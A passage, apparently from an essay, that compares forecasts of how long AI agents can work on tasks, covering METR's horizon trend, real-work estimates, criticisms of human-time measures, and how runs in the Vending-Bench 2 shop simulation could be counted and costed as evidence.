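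Ramez Naam, a sceptic of the fastest forecasts, prefers records of real work. He estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's trend and a general capability index overestimate these by factors of 41 and 33. Part of the difference comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows a codebase may finish a task up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR pays. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves the forecasts too high by factors of about 4.1 and 3.3, or seven to eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. Naam's evidence that the 80% horizon is growing slowly is more damaging to the fast forecasts, because a higher starting point can't make up for slower growth.

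In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to using human time to measure difficulty. METR's data partly support him, since agents consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and fail at others, which shows that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. But the objection doesn't explain why horizons measured this way have grown so regularly, and a rough measure can still be useful for forecasting if its errors stay similar from year to year.

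These forecasts make little visible use of simulated shops and games. They rest on METR's tasks, general capability indices, expert opinion or records of real work. Yet Witkin's criticisms of METR's tasks suggest a use for such simulations. He points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, has suppliers who cheat, a starting balance of $500 and payments that the agent can't reverse. A simulated year would also take a human roughly 27 hours to play, which is long by METR's standards.

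Forecasters can't put a shop's balance directly on METR's chart, because a balance has no natural threshold for success and much of it depends on bargaining. They could instead count a run as a success if the agent trades for the whole year without a derailment, and measure how often each model succeeds. With five runs per model, even a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty-nine runs without a derailment would lower that limit to 5%, but would cost about $48,000 for GPT-6 Astra and $6,100 for GPT-6 Sol.
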